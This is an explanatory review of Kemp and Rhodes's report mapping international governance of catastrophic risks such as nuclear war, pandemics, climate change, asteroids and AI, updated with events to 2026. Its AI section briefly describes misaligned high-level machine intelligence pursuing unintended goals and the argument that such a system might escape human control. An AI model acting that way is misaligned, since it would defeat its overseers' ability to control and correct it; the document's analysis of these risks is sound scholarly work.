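# Kemp and Rhodes's "The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance"

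## What is the report, and how was its map made?

*The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (2019), by Luke Kemp and Catherine Rhodes, surveys the treaties, international organisations and informal networks that deal with dangers large enough to kill a substantial part of humanity. It covers eight such dangers, including nuclear war, pandemics and artificial intelligence. It also covers two conditions, inequality and ecological collapse, that can make societies more vulnerable to them. Kemp and Rhodes conclude that international governance of these risks is fragmented and insufficient, and that no central body has the power to foresee catastrophes or coordinate the response to them.

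Kemp and Rhodes worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. They wrote the report for the Global Challenges Foundation, which brings together people from academia, politics, business and civil society to work on global risks. The foundation dates the report to 2019, but CSER's page for *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (2020) gives the publication date as 6 January 2020. The report came out again on 3 September 2024 as chapter 19 of *An Anthology of Global Risk*, edited by SJ Beard and Tom Hobson. The anthology lists Rhodes first, so the work is also cited as Rhodes and Kemp (2024). Despite the later date, the chapter's notes cite nothing published after 2019, and its pages on pandemics never mention COVID-19.

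Kemp and Rhodes wrote the report because the risks were becoming better known but few people had studied who governs them. The Doomsday Clock, the best-known attempt to show how close the world is to disaster, tracks only a few dangers and does not reflect how they are governed. A handful of earlier studies had asked whether international law or the United Nations was fit to handle catastrophic risk, but Kemp and Rhodes found them cursory because none had systematically examined the different hazards and vulnerabilities. Their complaint has held up fairly well. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025), a review that Kemp co-wrote, counted around ten documents on the subject in 2010 and more than 150 in 2023, but the share devoted to governance shrank over that period.

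### The terms

The report defines a global catastrophic risk as anything that could plausibly lead to the loss of 10% or more of the world's population, or roughly 770 million people in 2019. It sets no minimum probability, so a giant asteroid strike that might happen once in several hundred thousand years qualifies alongside nuclear war.

An existential risk is one that could plausibly cause human extinction or drastically and permanently curtail societal progress. The authors suggest global collapse as a lower bound, since nobody knows how a collapse would unfold in a world with weapons of mass destruction. Neither category quite contains the other. A long-lasting world dictatorship, which Jehn and colleagues give as an example of an existential catastrophe, might kill far fewer than one person in ten. The report focuses on catastrophe more broadly, and its authors add that many of the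 issues they map could also become existential.

Hazards are the direct threats, such as a pandemic or an eruption. Drivers are the underlying conditions that make a society more vulnerable to them.

The remaining terms come from international relations. A regime is usually defined as the set of principles, norms, rules and decision procedures on which states' expectations converge in one area of their dealings. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) adopt this definition. They define fragmentation as a patchwork of institutions that work on the same issue but differ in scope, membership and often rules. Its opposite, centralisation, puts the issue under one umbrella body.

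"Regime complex" is a harder term, and Kemp used it in two senses within a few weeks. Rhodes and Kemp apply it to every area they map, meaning "a constellation of institutions addressing the same international issue". They credit the idea to *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, by the political scientists Keohane and Victor (2011), which describes a "loosely-coupled set of specific regimes". A draft of that article (Keohane and Victor 2010) places regime complexes on a scale between a single integrated institution that imposes comprehensive rules from the top and a scatter of institutions with no core and hardly any links. The separate regimes in a complex have real connections but no overall architecture. Keohane and Victor's example is climate change. The UN climate convention, clubs such as the G20, the World Bank's funds and the ozone treaty all bear on emissions, and none has authority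 over the others.

Cihon and colleagues define a regime complex more strictly in a conference paper of February 2020. They require three or more regimes on a common issue, with overlapping membership and interactions that could cause problems. Their example of such an interaction is the ozone treaty, which encouraged hydrofluorocarbons as a substitute for the gases that damage the ozone layer, although hydrofluorocarbons are potent greenhouse gases.

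How much of the map shows a true "regime complex" depends on which of two definitions is used. Climate change and nuclear weapons would probably qualify under either. Solar geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet by reflecting sunlight, would not. Its diagram is captioned "regime complex", even though Kemp and Rhodes themselves report wide agreement that it has no distinct regime. Unknown risks have the same problem, since Kemp and Rhodes find no well-established arrangements for identifying them. In practice, the caption means only that some institutions have some relevance to the issue.

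### From ten risks to eight hazards and two drivers

Kemp and Rhodes first had to decide what counts as governance. They focused on states acting through treaties and intergovernmental organisations, but also included scientific networks, campaign groups, companies and the media, because in some areas little else exists. They gave more space to agreements between pairs of states when covering nuclear war, and to networks of experts when covering asteroids and volcanoes.

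To choose the hazards, Kemp and Rhodes consulted colleagues and drew on earlier surveys, especially the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks Annual Report 2018*. That report lists ten risks: nuclear warfare, biological and chemical warfare, catastrophic climate change, ecological collapse, pandemics, asteroid impact, supervolcanic eruption, solar geoengineering, artificial intelligence and unknown risks. Kemp and Rhodes merged pandemics with biological and chemical warfare because many of the same institutions deal with both. A disease surveillance network, for example, is useful whether an outbreak began in nature or in a weapons laboratory. They also classed ecological collapse as a driver rather than a hazard, which left eight hazards.

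Kemp and Rhodes chose the drivers by a different method. They reasoned that past collapses of civilisations are the closest recurring analogues to a global catastrophe, so they began with a list of contributors to such collapses from Kemp's 2019 BBC Future essay. The list consists of environmental degradation, climatic change, declining returns on complexity, declining returns on energy, inequality, oligarchy, and outside shocks such as disease, war and natural disaster. They removed whatever the hazards already covered. They also left out declining returns on complexity and energy, which they judged too new and too theoretical to approach directly, and merged oligarchy into inequality. This left environmental degradation and inequality.

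This is a reasonable way to start, but it doesn't show that these two drivers matter most. Two other candidates were dropped because they were hard to study, and they may be just as dangerous. The historical analogy is also looser than it sounds, because the societies that collapsed were regional and none of them had nuclear weapons.

The line between hazard and driver is also not very firm. Kemp and Rhodes divided ecological collapse into parts using the planetary boundaries framework, a list of environmental systems that together give humanity a "safe operating space". They left climate change out of these parts because they had already treated it as a hazard. The map therefore puts climate change among the hazards and biodiversity loss among the drivers, though both are in the same framework.

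### Diagrams, tables and red icons

The authors then drew a diagram of the institutions at work in every area except inequality, with two diagrams for the merged area of pandemics and weapons. Each area also has a written summary that ends in a table with rows for coverage, gaps, and issues requiring attention. In the asteroid table, for example, they rate coverage as good for finding and tracking objects and for planning how to deflect them, but poor for readiness to cope with an impact. They list general disaster response as a gap, and reliance on informal partners who might withdraw as an issue requiring attention. Further sections cover the UN as a whole and non-state actors.

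The report summarizes its results in a figure that marks gaps in areas of governance with red icons. Larger icons indicate more significant and pressing gaps. A companion figure describes the state of the gaps in each area.

Rhodes and Kemp give no rule in their text for sizing the icons, neither a scale nor a scoring procedure. In their recommendations, they candidly write that it will take more information to establish "whether and on what basis" anyone can compare areas of governance, which is awkward because their figure already compares them.

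The asteroid case shows why a rule would help. The abstract lists asteroid impacts among the areas with more gaps than effective policy, but Kemp and Rhodes find in the body that the arrangements for spotting and deflecting asteroids seem to work well. Both judgements can be right if weak preparation for an impact outweighs good work on preventing one, but a reader cannot tell how much weight each received.

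The report comes closest to a rule for identifying gaps in its pages on volcanoes. A super-volcanic eruption happens about once in 17,000 years, far more often than a globally catastrophic asteroid impact, yet there is even less governance for it. Kemp and Rhodes infer that this is probably a major gap. Comparing a hazard's likelihood with its governance is sensible, but they don't do this for the other hazards, and nuclear war and artificial intelligence have no long geological record from which to estimate a frequency.

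### What a selective map can support

Kemp and Rhodes call their mapping "representative but not exhaustive". An exhaustive one would hardly have been feasible, since one database they cite lists 1,300 multilateral environmental agreements and over 2,200 bilateral ones. They chose the treaties and efforts they regarded as key, but did not state their criteria.

This kind of selection most weakens claims that governance is missing, because supporting them requires having looked everywhere, while a few good examples are enough to show that governance exists. Many of the report's most striking findings are about absences. Kemp and Rhodes sometimes have better support for these than their own sample. On solar geoengineering, for instance, they rely on legal scholars who had searched that field in detail. But ocean acidification has no entry in their text, although it is among the planetary boundaries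 they set out to cover. They also acknowledge that they could not assess how far intelligence agencies share information about emerging risks, which might be important.

Other surveys have used more explicit procedures. Jehn and colleagues published their search terms, data and code so that another team could repeat the count. For *Hazards with escalation potential*, the UN's disaster risk office (UNDRR) combined a literature review with an expert survey and consultations. A similar survey would have given Kemp and Rhodes an outside check on the size of their icons. They did consult colleagues, but they report using those consultations only to draw up the list of hazards.

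### Coverage and effectiveness

"Coverage" in the tables means that an institution addresses some part of a problem, whether or not it solves it. Kemp and Rhodes describe biodiversity loss and climate change as "well, but ineffectively, covered". A treaty can have nearly universal membership, a secretariat and a budget while the problem it was meant to stop gets worse.

Kemp and Rhodes judge an arrangement's effectiveness partly by its design. They consider whether it has means of enforcement and compliance, and whether it deals with the underlying collective action problem, in which each state gains by leaving the effort to others. They also look at trends in the world, such as emissions, wildlife populations or the share of wealth held by the richest 1%.

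Neither kind is conclusive alone, because strong rules may go unused and a worsening trend might have been worse still without the treaty. The ozone layer is the most convincing case because the two agree. The Montreal Protocol restricts trade with states outside it and has an enforcement mechanism, the use of ozone-depleting substances has fallen, and the hole has begun to shrink. The trend is of little use for nuclear war, since the absence of a war so far could reflect good governance or luck.

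Effectiveness is also only one possible standard. Keohane and Victor proposed judging a regime complex by its coherence, determinacy, sustainability, accountability and epistemic quality as well. Rhodes and Kemp touch on several of these, such as when they ask whether poorer states can take part in so many forums, but they do not assess every area on the map against such a list. Two areas with icons of the same size might therefore be failing in different ways.

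### Hazards and drivers since 2019

Separating hazards from drivers was a step away from older practice. Jehn and colleagues describe early work on catastrophic risk as assessing each large hazard separately. Critics objected that risk also depends on who is exposed, how vulnerable they are and how they respond. Kemp and Rhodes partly met that objection by giving drivers their own part of the map, although they use "driver" and "vulnerability" almost interchangeably. The two words can describe different effects. Ecological damage may leave a society less able to withstand a pandemic, and it may also help to start one by bringing people into closer contact with wild animals.

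By 2025 Kemp and other researchers were using a finer division into four parts. They kept hazards and vulnerabilities, and added amplification and latent risk. Amplification is the process by which a shock grows far beyond its direct impact. In March 2021, for example, one container ship blocked the Suez Canal and cost billions of dollars in lost trade. Latent risk lies dormant until conditions change. For example, if the world came to rely on releasing reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to keep it cool, suddenly stopping would cause very rapid warming.

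The 2019 map touches on latent risk, since its list of missing rules for solar geoengineering includes rules for maintenance as well as deployment, but it does not treat amplification separately. To cover amplification, it would need entries on shipping, food trade and other networks through which a local failure can spread, and on the world's growing dependence on complex technical systems. Kemp and Rhodes had set aside complexity, along with one other candidate, as too theoretical.

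## What does it find about nuclear, biological, climate and other risks?

Apart from artificial intelligence, Kemp and Rhodes cover seven hazards and two drivers. The table summarizes what they found about each in 2019.

| Risk | Main institutions | Coverage | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Non-Proliferation Treaty, International Atomic Energy Agency, US–Russian arms treaties | Many treaties on prevention, with some success in cutting arsenals and limiting their spread | Preparedness for a large-scale war and response to it |
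| Pandemics, biological and chemical weapons | World Health Organization (WHO), Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions | Broad, from natural outbreaks to deliberate attacks | Verification of the biological weapons ban; national capacity to contain outbreaks |
| Climate change | UN climate convention, Kyoto Protocol, Paris Agreement | Wide, on science, emissions and adaptation | Tipping points, extreme warming, fossil fuel extraction |
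| Solar geoengineering | Convention on Biological Diversity, 1976 ban on hostile environmental modification | Non-binding moratoriums and work programmes | Binding rules on research, deployment and maintenance |
| Asteroid impact | UN space committee and office, networks of astronomers and space agencies | Good on detection, warning and deflection planning | Preparedness for an impact |
| Super-volcanic eruption | Scientific associations, national observatories | Very limited, mostly shared monitoring and research | A global body with a mandate, common alert levels, preparedness |
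| Unknown risks | UN Chief Executives Board, existing surveillance systems | Early foresight work only | The whole area |
| Inequality (driver) | Tax cooperation centred on the OECD, Sustainable Development Goal 10 | Partial, mostly exchange of tax information | Direct rules on wealth or income |
| Ecological collapse (driver) | UN Environment Programme, Convention on Biological Diversity, Montreal Protocol | Effective on ozone, ineffective on biodiversity, partial on chemicals | Nitrogen, phosphorus, aerosols, freshwater, tipping points |

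The areas with the most treaties are not necessarily in good shape. A common reason is that nobody can make states obey them.

### Law without enforcement

The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention each outlaw a whole class of weapon, but the institutions supporting them differ greatly. Both define the ban by purpose, so it covers methods that were unknown when the treaties were written. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the chemical ban. In 2019, Rhodes and Kemp put its staff at about 500 and its annual budget at around €70 million. It runs inspections, and a board of scientists advises it on new technology. The biological ban had a support unit of three people and no verification system. States had tried to negotiate one but failed in the early 2000s. The lack of verification matters because the same equipment and research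 can serve medicine or a weapons programme, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

Inspectors do not guarantee compliance, though. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) reports that both government and opposition forces used chemical weapons repeatedly in the Syrian civil war, and that the OPCW has found evidence of repeated use of riot control agents in Ukraine. Investigators have struggled to attribute attacks quickly, and years of deadlock among the permanent members of the UN Security Council have made it hard to hold anyone to account. The chemical regime is much better than the biological one at finding out what happened, but not obviously better at punishing violations.

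The Biological Weapons Convention also relies on the Security Council to investigate complaints. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the UN's disaster risk office, describe the first use of the convention's full complaints procedure. In 2022 Russia accused Ukraine and the United States of breaking the convention. Russia called a formal consultation, which reached no consensus, and then asked the council to investigate. The council rejected the proposal, largely for lack of evidence. How it would handle a well-founded complaint is still unknown, but a permanent member could presumably veto any complaint against itself.

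States returned to the subject in December 2022, when they set up a working group whose remit includes compliance and verification. In May 2025 Sundaram and Mani still listed the lack of a verification regime among the convention's weaknesses. The Global Challenges Foundation's 2026 report mentions discussions of a mechanism for reviewing new science and technology under the convention. Such a mechanism would help with another gap Kemp and Rhodes identify, but it would not check what a state does in its laboratories.

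Climate law is weak in a different way, because it requires so little that there is not much to enforce. The Paris Agreement of 2015 added only one binding duty to the 1992 climate convention. Each state must submit a pledge every five years, but it decides what to pledge. According to Kemp and Rhodes, negotiators weakened the agreement's structure so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. The agreement aims to keep warming well below 2°C, but the median projections they cited ranged from about 2.6°C to 3.5°C by 2100.

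International rules on inequality are weaker still. The Sustainable Development Goal on reducing it is non-binding and has no concrete objectives, and Kemp and Rhodes doubt that exchanging tax information will do much without something as drastic as a global wealth tax. Inequality between countries fell from about 44 to 39 on the Gini index between 2000 and 2016, largely because China and India grew richer, but the richest 1% increased their share of the world's wealth from 25–30% in the 1980s to roughly 40% in 2016. Kemp and Rhodes treat the second trend as proof that the existing patchwork of rules is ineffective, though it is a weak test because hardly any of those rules address inequality directly.

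Ozone is the exception. Kemp and Rhodes credit the success of the 1985 Vienna Convention and the 1987 Montreal Protocol largely to the protocol's trade restrictions and enforcement mechanism. Countries that stay out lose suppliers and customers for the restricted chemicals, and lose more as membership grows. Members that break the rules can face enforcement. These measures weaken the usual temptation to let other countries bear the cost, whereas a state that leaves the Paris Agreement faces no comparable consequences.

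This explanation is plausible, but Kemp and Rhodes give it in one sentence and do not weigh it against others. Relatively few companies made these chemicals, and industry had substitutes for many of them. Replacing coal, oil and gas is a far larger task, so a trade restriction that worked for refrigerants might provoke much more resistance if governments applied it to energy.

### Planning for the expected case

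Even a well-enforced climate treaty could fail to address the worst outcomes. Kemp and Rhodes found no dedicated mechanism in the main climate treaties for responding rapidly to a looming tipping point or recovering from an unforeseen climate catastrophe. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the Earth system, such as an ice sheet or a rainforest, shifts abruptly and often irreversibly into a new state. Governments had built their institutions around average warming, even though research on tipping points and their early warning signals had already advanced substantially.

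Manjana Milkoreit, a researcher at the University of Oslo, develops this point in the Global Challenges Foundation's 2026 report. She argues that temperature targets, carbon budgets and national adaptation plans are all based on the assumption that change will be gradual, predictable and reversible. Crossing a threshold commits the system to a change that later emission cuts may not undo. A treaty with progress reviews every five years is much better suited to gradual change than to crossing a threshold.

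The case for worrying about tipping points has become stronger since 2019. According to the same report, the average temperature in 2024 was 1.55°C above the pre-industrial level, and warm-water coral reefs have already passed their tipping point. One year above 1.5°C does not breach the Paris goal, which concerns the long-term average. Existing climate policy reduces the chance of extreme warming by cutting emissions, but it lacks a plan for what to do when an early warning arrives.

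A government facing extreme warming might try to cool the planet quickly by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. Kemp and Rhodes found that binding international law barely covers this. The closest treaty is the 1976 convention against hostile environmental modification, which states agreed to after the United States tried to use the weather as a weapon in Vietnam. It covers only military or other hostile uses, and its preamble is favorable to peaceful ones.

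In 2010 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity decided that no climate-related geoengineering that may affect biodiversity should take place until there is an adequate scientific basis for it, except for small, controlled studies. The decision is not binding, and the United States, one of the countries most likely to develop the technology, does not belong to the convention. States also have a general duty under customary law to avoid serious harm to other countries' territory, but Kemp and Rhodes think this duty is unlikely to deter deployment or even smaller field tests. Public opinion may have done more than the law to restrain geoengineering. The SPICE project, which sought to test a delivery system outdoors in 2011, met a severe backlash.

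### Prevention before response

Nuclear treaties aim to reduce arsenals, stop more countries from acquiring weapons, keep rivals in communication and create zones free of nuclear arms. They contain little about what to do after a war. Kemp and Rhodes estimate that 80–95% of people within one to four kilometres of a targeted city centre might die at once, and that a large enough war could cause a nuclear winter, in which harvests collapse and famine spreads around the world. The International Atomic Energy Agency has conventions and networks of responders for nuclear accidents, but it is unclear whether anyone could scale them up. Kemp and Rhodes therefore conclude that the most significant gaps probably lie in the general system for disaster preparedness and response.

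That system centres on the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the Sendai Framework, four priorities and seven targets that governments agreed for 2015 to 2030. Both focus on natural disasters well below the catastrophic scale. The office has since taken more interest in extreme risks. In 2023 it published a briefing note with the International Science Council on hazards that could be catastrophic or existential, but the note does not make anyone responsible for feeding people through a nuclear winter.

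For asteroids, super-eruptions and unknown risks, Kemp and Rhodes also leave much of the response to general disaster arrangements, so half of the eight hazards depend on a system that they doubt could cope. This finding is useful because a large asteroid, a super-eruption and a nuclear war could all cool the climate and ruin harvests, so one good plan for failed harvests would help with all three. It would also help with some dangers that nobody has identified yet, which is why Kemp and Rhodes give general preparedness a higher priority than trying to spot unknown risks in advance.

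Even so, Kemp and Rhodes understate the failure to disarm by placing the largest nuclear gap in disaster response. They write that the remaining arsenals could still cause a nuclear winter and that the nuclear-armed states showed no sign of moving significantly towards disarmament in the coming decades. But they list these facts under coverage and issues requiring attention, not in the row for gaps. For pandemics, they do count weak performance as a gap, even though the area has plenty of institutions. Disaster response is also more limited than disarmament, because it cannot save the people in the targeted cities and, as they acknowledge, the conflict that led to war might already have damaged the capacity to respond.

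The prospects for disarmament have worsened since the paper was published. New START, the last treaty limiting the strategic arsenals of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, say this leaves the two countries with no bilateral limit on such weapons for the first time in decades. They mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

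The US, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised dialogue on nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks. President Trump wants a new treaty that includes China. China has little reason to accept limits because its arsenal is much smaller. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that China has more than 600 warheads, while the US and Russia have more than 5,000 each.

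The governance of asteroids and super-eruptions shows the same preference for prevention. Super-eruptions happen far more often than catastrophic impacts, yet asteroids have a UN committee with 92 member states, a warning network and an advisory group of space agencies. Volcanoes have a scientific association and a loose federation of 80 observatories in 33 countries. No global organisation has a mandate to manage volcanic risk, there is no standard system of alert levels, and some sites lack adequate monitoring. Scientists also share volcanic data more slowly than asteroid data, since one global database on volcanic unrest allows a two-year delay before release.

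The most likely reason asteroids get more attention than volcanic eruptions is that engineers can deflect an asteroid. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about 33 minutes. Nobody knows how to stop an eruption, so volcanic governance has to consist mostly of preparedness and response, which are the weakest part of governance everywhere. Giving more attention to the hazard that engineers can prevent makes some sense, because a successful deflection avoids the whole loss, but it leaves eruptions with less protection even though they are more frequent.

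The gap in governing volcanic risk may also be wider than the map suggests. Sundaram and Mani cite a 2021 study by Mani and others, which argued that eruptions smaller than a super-eruption could still have global effects by disrupting shipping lanes and submarine cables clustered nearby.

### COVID-19 and asteroid 2024 YR4

Kemp and Rhodes rated the breadth of biological governance as good but judged pandemic preparedness inadequate. They warned that states tend to put their own populations ahead of an effective global response, as they had during the 2009 influenza pandemic. WHO declared COVID-19 an international health emergency on 30 January 2020, just over three weeks after CSER published their study.

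Both warnings proved largely correct. The legally binding International Health Regulations require states to report dangerous outbreaks and build the capacity to handle them. Sundaram and Mani cite research finding that many countries applied the regulations only in part, did not know them well enough or deliberately ignored them. Governments closed borders, schools and workplaces largely independently of one another. WHO could not order them to act differently even after declaring an emergency, because the recommendations that follow a declaration are not binding.

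Kemp and Rhodes relied partly on the 2019 Global Health Security Index, which correctly found that no country was fully prepared for a pandemic. But the index also ranked the United States and the United Kingdom as the two best-prepared countries, and both went on to suffer heavily from COVID-19. Measuring a country's laboratories and plans evidently did little to predict how well its government would use them.

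COVID-19 killed far less than 10% of the world's population, so it was not a global catastrophe by Kemp and Rhodes's definition. If anything, this strengthens their conclusion, because institutions that struggled with COVID-19 would probably do worse against a much deadlier disease.

Governments have tried to repair some of the damage. They amended the health regulations in 2024, and in April 2025, after more than three years of often contentious talks, negotiators finished the text of a WHO Pandemic Agreement. The World Health Assembly adopted it the following month, but the agreement could not open for signature until the assembly had also adopted an annex on how countries would share samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines developed from them. This was one of the hardest questions, and the annex still had to be negotiated. Countries were already disputing the issue in 2006 and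 2007, when the international system for sharing influenza samples broke down.

Public attention may be fading faster than the negotiations are progressing. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2020* (2020) credited COVID-19 with drawing the world's attention to catastrophic risks and their governance. The foundation's annual report for 2022 (2023) still had chapters on pandemics and supervolcanic eruptions, but the 2026 edition has neither.

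The asteroid system passed an easier test. On 27 December 2024, a telescope in Chile detected the asteroid 2024 YR4. By 29 January 2025, astronomers estimated a 1.3% chance that it would hit the Earth in December 2032. This was above the 1% threshold for an international warning, so the UN's space office notified every member state, the first time it had needed to do so. The estimate peaked at 3.1%, then fell to 0.004% by 24 February as observatories around the world calculated the asteroid's orbit more precisely.

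These events support the map's good rating for detection and warning, but they are weaker evidence about everything else. The asteroid was about 60 metres across and could have devastated a city, but not the world. The space agencies' advisory group decided that it was too early to plan a mission, and the danger passed before any government had to choose between deflection and evacuation. The timing was also lucky. After early April 2025 the asteroid would be too faint to observe from Earth until 2028, so if the estimated chance of impact had stayed near 3%, governments would have waited about three years with little new information.

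### Fragmentation in 2026

The foundation that commissioned the map takes much the same view of governance today. In *A system under stress*, the conclusion to the foundation's 2026 report, Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape (2026) call governance "fragmented". They complain that separate agencies deal with forests, oceans and emissions, although damage in one area spreads to the others. Elsewhere in the report, Wilfred Wan of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute describes the same problem with weapons. Diplomats discuss nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and outer space in separate forums, he writes, even though a conflict that begins with satellites or computer networks could escalate to nuclear war.

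The foundation now puts more emphasis on the failure to carry out existing rules than on missing ones. According to its 2026 report, countries have met only about a tenth of the hundreds of global environmental and development targets they have agreed to. The world has now crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries, most recently the one for ocean acidification. Rhodes and Kemp list ocean acidification among the boundaries but don't describe how it is governed.

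This agreement is not quite independent confirmation, because the foundation paid for the original map, and Sundaram and Mani work at the centre that produced it. But the later reports add new cases. In the most telling one, Mineur and colleagues compare asteroids with the Atlantic Ocean circulation that shapes the weather across much of the Northern Hemisphere. A 1% chance of an asteroid impact triggers a coordinated international response, but there is no comparable trigger for a collapse of the circulation, which they consider far more likely.

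But the asteroid system would be hard to copy for the ocean circulation. Three centres can calculate an asteroid's orbit independently and compare their answers within days. Estimates for the ocean circulation depend on climate models that disagree, and the remedy would require changing the world's energy supply rather than launching a single space mission.

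## What did it find about AI, and how much of that still holds?

Kemp and Rhodes focus on particular AI systems and uses that could cause a global catastrophe. They don't treat AI as one thing to regulate because it is a set of techniques and research fields, and experts disagree about whether law can govern it as a class. A rule broad enough to cover all of it would apply to spam filters as well as missiles. They name three systems and uses that they consider governable: AI-enabled cyberwarfare, lethal autonomous weapons, and misaligned or misused high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is a general AI system with roughly the cognitive abilities of a human. A misaligned system pursues goals that its makers did not intend.

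Narrowing the subject like this is sensible and resembles the way the biological and chemical weapons treaties ban by purpose. But Rhodes and Kemp never explain how each of the three could kill a tenth of humanity. For HLMI, there is at least a familiar argument that a system that can outsmart people in every domain might escape their control. A cyberattack would presumably have to cut off power and food across several continents, or set off a nuclear war. It is harder to see how autonomous weapons would reach the threshold when ordinary weapons would not, unless they become cheap enough to use in enormous numbers.

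### The three dangers in 2019

Rhodes and Kemp found "essentially no governance" of cyberwarfare at the international level, with two minor exceptions. One was the Tallinn Manual, which gives non-binding advice on how international law applies to cyberspace. They write that only NATO members had endorsed it. The other was an information security agreement among six members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a group that includes China and Russia. They add that the agreement failed to win enough support in the UN General Assembly.

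Both descriptions are slightly inaccurate. Legal experts wrote the Tallinn Manual at the invitation of a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia, and it expresses their views rather than any government's official position. The Shanghai agreement does bind its members. The General Assembly never endorsed a separate code of conduct, which members of the group proposed in 2011 and again in 2015.

A larger omission is the UN's own work. In 2015 a group of government experts agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave online, including one against deliberately damaging another country's critical infrastructure, and the General Assembly then called on all states to follow them. These norms are weak, but they have far wider backing than either of the two exceptions.

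The obvious forum for regulating autonomous weapons was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. States could add a protocol on autonomous weapons, but Kemp and Rhodes reported that the great powers were uninterested and that success was unlikely in the foreseeable future. They also noted that the convention has no means of enforcing its decisions.

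No international law directly governed HLMI. The "coverage" row of Kemp and Rhodes's AI table lists no treaty or international organisation, only expert communities and campaigners. Companies regulated themselves, and academic groups worked with them on safety and policy. Kemp and Rhodes name CSER, their own employer, as one of these groups, and it was in contact with DeepMind and OpenAI.

### How many developers worked on safety?

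As evidence of what companies were doing, Rhodes and Kemp cite a 2017 survey of 45 HLMI projects in 30 countries and report that only 15 were directly involved in safety research. The survey, Baum's *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, tried to find every active project on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. AGI is a broader category than HLMI, because a system can be general and still be far less capable than a human.

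Baum's abstract confirms the 45 projects but gives no number for safety. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) reclassified the original 45 and found 13 with dedicated safety efforts, slightly below the earlier figure of 15. Four more acknowledged the issue without working on it, and two dismissed it. For the other 26, public sources were too thin to tell. The new survey also corrected two of the old safety classifications as errors or oversights, which might explain the difference.

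The 26 projects with no evidence either way matter more than the exact number, because "only 15" suggests that the other 30 all ignored safety. Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge that public data may exaggerate the neglect, though they still think it was widespread. When they widened their search to include a database of companies and the code-sharing site GitHub, the 2017 total rose to 70 projects. Of these, 16 were active on safety, which lowers the share from a third to less than a quarter. In 2020, 18 of 72 projects were active on safety.

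A count of projects is also a poor measure of danger, because it gives a hobbyist the same weight as DeepMind. The largest projects in 2020 had over 100 times as many full-time staff as the smallest. DeepMind and OpenAI were among the four largest, and Fitzgerald and colleagues place both in a cluster of companies that engaged with safety. So for the developers most likely to succeed, the survey supports the other part of Rhodes and Kemp's claim, that many firms took part in safety work. It doesn't show whether that work was any good. It also predates Anthropic, which was founded in 2021 and is now one of the leading developers.

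### Institutions without the right mandate

In 2019 there was plenty of international activity on AI. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, had held annual summits on the uses of AI since 2017. But its regulatory powers cover telecommunications, such as the use of radio frequencies, and states had resisted its attempts to take on internet governance. Kemp and Rhodes mention legal arguments that the ITU's mandate could already extend to many AI systems, but they thought governments were unlikely to accept these arguments.

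The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had a committee on AI standards. Standards can set out how a company should document or test a system, but ISO cannot require anyone to use them, let alone stop a state from building a weapon. Other bodies were updating rules for their own sectors, such as the road traffic convention's provisions on autonomous vehicles. This work was useful but did not address the three dangers.

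Most of the many published sets of AI principles endorsed the common good, fairness, privacy and the avoidance of harm. Rhodes and Kemp object that these ideas are ambiguous and sometimes conflict, and that no one set had won general acceptance. It was also unclear what the principles implied for catastrophic uses. For example, a company can sincerely endorse "avoiding harm" without knowing which test results should stop it from releasing a model.

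### The rules in December 2026

Governments have added a good deal since then. The table sets out the main instruments for each danger.

| Instrument | Is it binding? | Whom does it bind? | Does it address catastrophic harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva decision on autonomous weapons (2026) | Legal force of the future rules undecided | No state yet | Not directly; it concerns the laws of war |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime (2024) | Yes, after 40 ratifications | States that ratify | No |
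| UN norms on state behaviour online (2015) | No | No one legally, though they address all states | Partly, through critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Yes | Companies that supply AI in the EU | Yes, within "systemic risk" |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | Yes, after five ratifications | States that ratify | Not specifically |
| Manchester Compact (proposed 2026) | Not yet agreed | No one | Yes, loss of human control |

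**Autonomous weapons.** On 21 November 2026, members of the weapons convention agreed in Geneva to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons, but the text leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the convention has 128 parties and that a group of government experts will report back in 2028.

The wording matters because a clear majority of states had wanted a stronger text. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account by a writer on the laws of war, describes how the draft grew weaker. Early in the week, most states backed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. At about two in the morning on the last day, the draft still included the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected to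 both. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions was gone.

Russia could do this because the convention works by consensus, which in practice gives every member a veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, and Stanciuc relays diplomats' accounts that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. States such as Austria and Brazil, which wanted a treaty, softened their position in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

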